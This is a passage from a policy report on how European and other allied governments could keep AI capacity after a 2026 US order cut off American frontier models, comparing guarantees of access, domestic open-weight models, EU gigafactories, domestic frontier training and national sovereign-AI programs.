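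Competitors immediately used the risk of export controls to market their own models. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promised "borderless" access. Japan's Sakana AI offered a model "without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser call these announcements responses to the order. The companies could have changed their marketing in a day, but they must have spent much longer developing the models.

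Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers choose among many models. Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. But much of this growth probably came before June, and OpenRouter's customers can switch models far more easily than most companies can.

CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, says European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers. In the available examples, customers are adding suppliers more than they are leaving American ones. Traders Union's *European firms reduce reliance on American AI providers* reports that Siemens uses Chinese, American and European models, while Renault works with Google, Microsoft, France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek. Both companies said they were already doing this.

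Some European public bodies had started replacing American products before the June order. Fortune (2026) reported that the European Parliament had replaced Google's search engine with the French service Qwant, and that Germany, France and the Netherlands had moved some public services off Microsoft's products. These decisions show that distrust of American suppliers was growing, but the order cannot have caused them.

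Survey results may help explain why few companies have left. In July, the ifo Institute surveyed 5,600 German companies and found that 88% used American cloud services, software or AI and 31% depended on them strongly, according to European Cloud (2026). In an IBM study, 73% of executives in Europe, the Middle East and Africa said that switching their main AI provider or model would be difficult (Heise's *Companies massively underestimate their AI dependencies*). Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that European businesses are also resisting political pressure to buy local technology, which they fear would be inefficient.

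Anthropic's sales do not show a mass departure of customers either. *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, from the investor newsletter Weiss Ratings, puts the company's annualized revenue at more than $65 billion in July, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. But that figure is projected from a short period, and most customers had not had time by July to find and test a replacement.

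Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive backup for some uses. He also thought no country was close enough to the United States in chips and data centers to make the Trump administration reconsider.

Allies can keep using an American service while preparing to do without it, as Europe did with GPS. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the possibility of losing access was enough to make Europe build its own system, Galileo, despite its long alliance with Washington.

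## What allies can use instead

No ally is likely to match the best American models soon. But for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, a government can run a weaker model that nobody abroad can switch off. The table lists the main options from cheapest to most expensive. All the costs are rough estimates.

| Option | Cost | What it protects against | What dependence remains |
|---|---|---|---|
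| Guarantees of access | Staff time and concessions in negotiations | A shutdown without notice or reasons | The United States can still break its promise |
| Open-weight models on domestic computers | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Losing hosted access | Foreign chips and, usually, foreign developers |
| Pooled regional computing | At least €4–5 billion per large site | Losing foreign cloud services | Foreign chips and often foreign models |
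| A frontier model trained at home | Billions of dollars, again for each generation | Losing both hosted models and new open-weight ones | Foreign chips and chipmaking |

### Guarantees of access

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend guarantees between governments, which would resemble those that countries negotiate for energy and defense supplies. The United States would publish its criteria for restricting models, consult allies before restricting one and offer remedies if it cut off their access. Even 30 days' notice in June would have given customers time to test another model.

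An ally would probably have to offer or threaten something to get access. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute wants Europe to secure access through contracts tied to data center investments and backed by credible trade threats, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Europe has leverage because the Dutch company ASML leads the world in making the machines that print advanced chips. But withholding those machines would eventually reduce the supply of chips that Europe needs.

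A government could also ask for a guarantee when it buys American technology. In April 2026 the Commerce Department opened applications for a program that helps groups of US companies sell packages of AI technology abroad. *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that the program's success may depend on how well it addresses buyers' wish for control.

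Any guarantee is weakest in an emergency, when US officials would most want to break it. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, plus an open-weight model. A customer with contracts at both Anthropic and OpenAI would have kept access to a leading model in June, but a rule covering all American developers would cut off both.

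In a June 2026 memorandum, the president similarly told US national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

### Open-weight models on domestic computers

Running an open-weight model takes far more hardware than storing it. At one byte per parameter, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. To run it, the model's developer recommends at least 64 AI chips working together.

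Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country would need tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for computers to run such models for its government and critical infrastructure. Adapting a model to a national language or a particular field would cost a few million more. Testing models and training people to operate them would cost tens of millions a year.

European governments gained another option in October 2026, when the French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4. The model has a trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them at a time, and covers every official EU language. Mistral trained it from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centers, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk'* (Franzen, 2026).

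Mistral let developers, security specialists and government authorities test Large 4 for about three weeks before publishing the weights. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral trained the model further during that time and improved its scores in coding and cyber defense. Mistral advertises Large 4 for defensive security work on customers' own computers.

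Amazon followed on December 1 with Ergo, which it presents as an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models. The Rundown AI reported that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two coding tests. Ergo may therefore suit a government that wants a cheap, non-Chinese model for routine work.

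Governments can choose among recent open-weight models from China, France and the United States, but any developer could keep its next model closed. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen told the Science Media Center that nobody should count on companies to keep releasing weights. He wants Europe to have several developers of its own.

A government that runs its own model also takes over work the developer normally does, such as monitoring for misuse and limiting what the model can reach. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions when its instructions are ambiguous. An agency that lets the model work on its network would have to limit the passwords and permissions it gives the model, and be able to revoke them quickly.

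### If the United States restricts Chinese models

In July 2026 the US government was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe two public appeals that followed. In one, the Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, asked officials to regulate the use of models rather than their publication. It accepted stricter rules for services that a company in an adversary country operates or controls, but not for published weights that an American company runs itself.

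Two days later, a coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Mistral argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign, and were arguing the opposite in Washington that week.

A US limit could affect allies even if it applied only to American companies. Suppose a Danish water company runs Kimi K3.1 Pro on servers it rents from AWS. If the United States barred AWS from hosting the model, the water company would lose it as suddenly as it lost Fable 5. A company with the weights on its own computers could keep using the model.

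The United States could also ask allies to avoid Chinese models in exchange for access to American ones. An ally that agreed would depend on Washington for both its main model and its choice of backup. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep lawfully obtained weights and enough computing power to run them, rather than rely on being able to download a model later. China could cause a similar problem by stopping its companies from publishing new models.

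### Europe's Tech Sovereignty Package

The European Commission presented its Tech Sovereignty Package on June 3, nine days before the US order. The package includes two proposed laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act and the Chips Act 2.0, which covers semiconductors (European Commission, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026). It also includes a strategy for open-source software and a plan for AI and digital technology in energy.

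The cloud law would require member states to assess foreign control over their cloud providers, using four levels. The most sensitive government systems would have to use EU-controlled services. DigiconAsia reports that the strictest level requires complete EU ownership, staff with EU security clearance and independent audits. Data sent to an AI model could not leave Europe.

These rules would prevent a repeat of what happened in Stockholm, where local servers did not protect customers because American companies controlled both the service and the model. But a ministry that moved to a European cloud would still need a model to run there. DigiconAsia expects the European Parliament and the member states to negotiate for 18 to 24 months, so the law is unlikely to help before late 2027.

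The package sets large financial goals, including €120 billion for semiconductors and €200 billion for data centers by 2036. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) notes that most of these figures are targets for attracting investment, and that public money covers only part of the total.

### The gigafactories

On July 30 the EU invited companies to bid for up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large computing centers for training and running models. The EU and its member states would spend about €10 billion and hope to attract €20 billion from private investors.

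Public authorities would promise to buy computing time once a center opened, so the companies would have to finance construction first. The EU can cover at most 17% of the cost of a center's computing equipment, and the participating countries have to contribute at least as much. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU has committed only €1 billion so far. Another €4 billion depends on a budget that member states have not yet agreed on.

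Bids for the AI gigafactories were due on November 12, but in October the EU postponed the deadline to December 3 after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Companies often submit complex bids at the last moment, so the absence of bids was weak evidence of a lack of interest. On November 5, the EU again postponed the deadline for one of the two groups of projects, to February 4, 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) says this was to give countries time to approve their contributions.

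Smaller countries could pool their resources. In November, Nokia, Telia and three other bidders announced plans for an AI gigafactory spread across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, reports that they would run the sites as a single center under European governance. Latvia could then share in a facility it could hardly afford alone.

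When EU leaders discussed AI in Dublin on November 13, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe would need at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty as a whole, Xinhua reported. The gigafactories would cost about 6% of that.

The planned gigafactories are also small by American standards. The plans call for four centers with at least 75,000 chips each and three with at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that one American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, already has about 550,000 chips. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that the biggest US technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year. The €30 billion gigafactory program, spread over several years, equals about 5% of that.

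The centers would not make Europe independent either. Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, describes letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. Europe would still need American exports to replace the centers' chips or add more.

American cloud companies may also be among the main customers. The EU's rules allow this because European demand may be too low at first to pay for the centers. The services these customers offer may be exempt from the centers' sovereignty conditions. If AWS rented half a gigafactory to run Claude, an order to Anthropic could still shut Claude down there.

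The EU planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the centers running within 18 months, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Even without further delays, most of the new computing power would arrive in the second half of 2028 or later.

### Training a frontier model at home

A cluster of 100,000 chips costs an estimated $3–5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A one-gigawatt data center costs nearly $40 billion. In *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, McNeil (2026) cites a Commission report that found electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China.

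The cost of training is also rising quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Epoch AI's estimate that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. Since 2016, it has multiplied by about 2.4 each year. They put the cost of training a 2026 frontier model in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and cite projections of $1–3 billion for late 2027.

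Matching an existing model gets cheaper, though. Better methods have halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Suppose a frontier model costs $300 million to train today and both trends continue:

| | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the newest frontier model | $300 million | $720 million to $1.05 billion | $1.7–3.7 billion |
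| Matching today's frontier model | $300 million | About $106 million | About $38 million |

A country that always trained last year's model could therefore save a lot of money, but it would stay a year behind. Such a model might be good enough to translate documents, but not to find software flaws before attackers with newer models do.

These estimates may be too high for efficient developers such as Anthropic, which says outsiders have typically overestimated the computing power it uses for training. But if Anthropic's efficiency comes from methods it keeps secret, a new European developer could not expect the same result just by buying the same chips.

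The final training run for a less ambitious model, such as Mistral Large 4, would cost about $23 million in computing. This estimate is based on 4,000 chips running for 60 days, or 5.76 million chip-hours, at an assumed price of $4 an hour. Staff, data and failed experiments are extra and can cost more than the final run.

European researchers disagree about whether Europe should attempt more. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wants an "Airbus moment", a joint European effort like the one that created the aircraft maker, covering models, chips and energy-efficient computing. Röttger thinks Europe cannot build models that compete with Mythos or Fable, however much it invests. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that only the United States and China are on a credible path to independent frontier models.

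Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said in June that Mistral had "fallen far behind" in two years. Mistral's Large 4 model has probably narrowed that gap, but it does not fix the shortage of data centers and power plants that he said Europe has.

### How independent national programs are

By mid-2026, 67 countries had at least one government-backed "sovereign AI" project, an effort to build AI capacity at home. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 projects in total.

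Many of these projects rely on American companies. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, 63% of the national computing and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one, so about half of all the projects have a known American partner. Nvidia alone supplies chips to 45% of the computing projects. The share of all projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August, so countries may be becoming somewhat more independent.

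The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It has developed its own open-weight Falcon models and has an agreement with the United States for a five-gigawatt data center campus. In return, it accepted US export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. Oracle, an American company, operates a $3.54 billion "sovereign" cloud for the UAE in Abu Dhabi, with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. The cloud can keep government data in the country, but a US order to Oracle could interrupt the service.

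Japan pays for domestic models and computers for selected purposes while continuing to buy from abroad, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. It has not tried to replace the whole American supply chain. CNAS figures show that Japan and the UAE together account for nearly two-thirds of the sovereign AI investment that governments have disclosed, though these figures combine announced plans with money already spent.

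**The European Union.** The EU is trying to build more of the supply chain than Japan is, but it has secured only part of the funding for this. Its combined market gives it more bargaining power than any member state has alone. For the next two years, though, Europeans will depend mainly on existing data centers and on models from Mistral or foreign developers.

In South Korea, a group led by SK Telecom trained a 519-billion-parameter model from scratch in about 73 days, using no more than 1,536 Nvidia chips, and published the weights for anyone to use commercially. News reports also named SK Telecom as the company in the dispute over Mythos Preview, so it has a practical reason to want a model that the US government cannot take away.

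CNAS found that models countries train from scratch are far behind the frontier, but some are still useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted the national model Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model did this better than Llama Scout, from the American company Meta.

### The precedent of satellite navigation

Europe, Russia and China each paid for an alternative to GPS, even though the United States was providing it for free. Europe built Galileo, Russia revived its own system, GLONASS, and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost of the three systems at tens of billions of dollars.

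Most phones use both Galileo and GPS, so their owners benefit from the American satellites but could still navigate without them. A company can do the same with AI models by using Claude every day and keeping Mistral Large 4 ready on its own servers.

A European frontier model would be harder to keep competitive than Galileo. Once Europe had enough satellites in orbit, Galileo could match GPS for years with maintenance and occasional replacements. A model that matched Mythos 5 today would fall behind within months, and Europe would have to pay for another.

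An American promise may also be less convincing for AI than it was for GPS. The US government runs GPS itself, whereas private companies own the frontier AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that these companies have obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government, so an ally would have to trust both the company and the US government.

### A cybersecurity agency that loses access overnight

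Suppose a European country's cybersecurity agency uses Mythos 5 to look for difficult software flaws and Fable 5 for routine work. One night a US order cuts off both. The agency has prepared by installing Mistral Large 4 on its own computers. The next morning, its work might look like this:

| Task | What happens |
|---|---|
| Sorting security alerts | Continues, with more mistakes for staff to catch |
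| Deciding which patches to install first | Continues |
| Checking new government software for common flaws | Continues, but more slowly |
| Looking for complex flaws in power grid software | Mostly stops |
| Writing exploits to prove that flaws are real | Mostly stops, unless specialists do it by hand |
| Testing the newest American models for dangerous abilities | Stops |

Kimi K3.1 Pro might let the agency continue some of the work on complex flaws and exploits. UK AISI found it about as good as Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks, but the tests did not measure how well it finds flaws in unfamiliar code. The agency would also need its government's permission to use a Chinese model. No substitute would help with testing American models, because that requires access to them.

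Computing power could limit the agency more than the quality of its backup model. Suppose the agency normally sends 40,000 requests a day to American models, 12,000 of them to check software, but its own computers can handle only 10,000. If alerts, patches and other urgent work take 8,000, only 2,000 remain for checking software, and the agency would have to drop five out of six of those checks.

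An unprepared agency could download the weights within a day or so, but buying and installing enough chips could take months. It could rent chips sooner from an American cloud company, but another US order could stop the replacement too. Woodward and Rogoyski advise organizations to practice switching to their backup regularly, so they discover missing software or insufficient computing power before they lose access.
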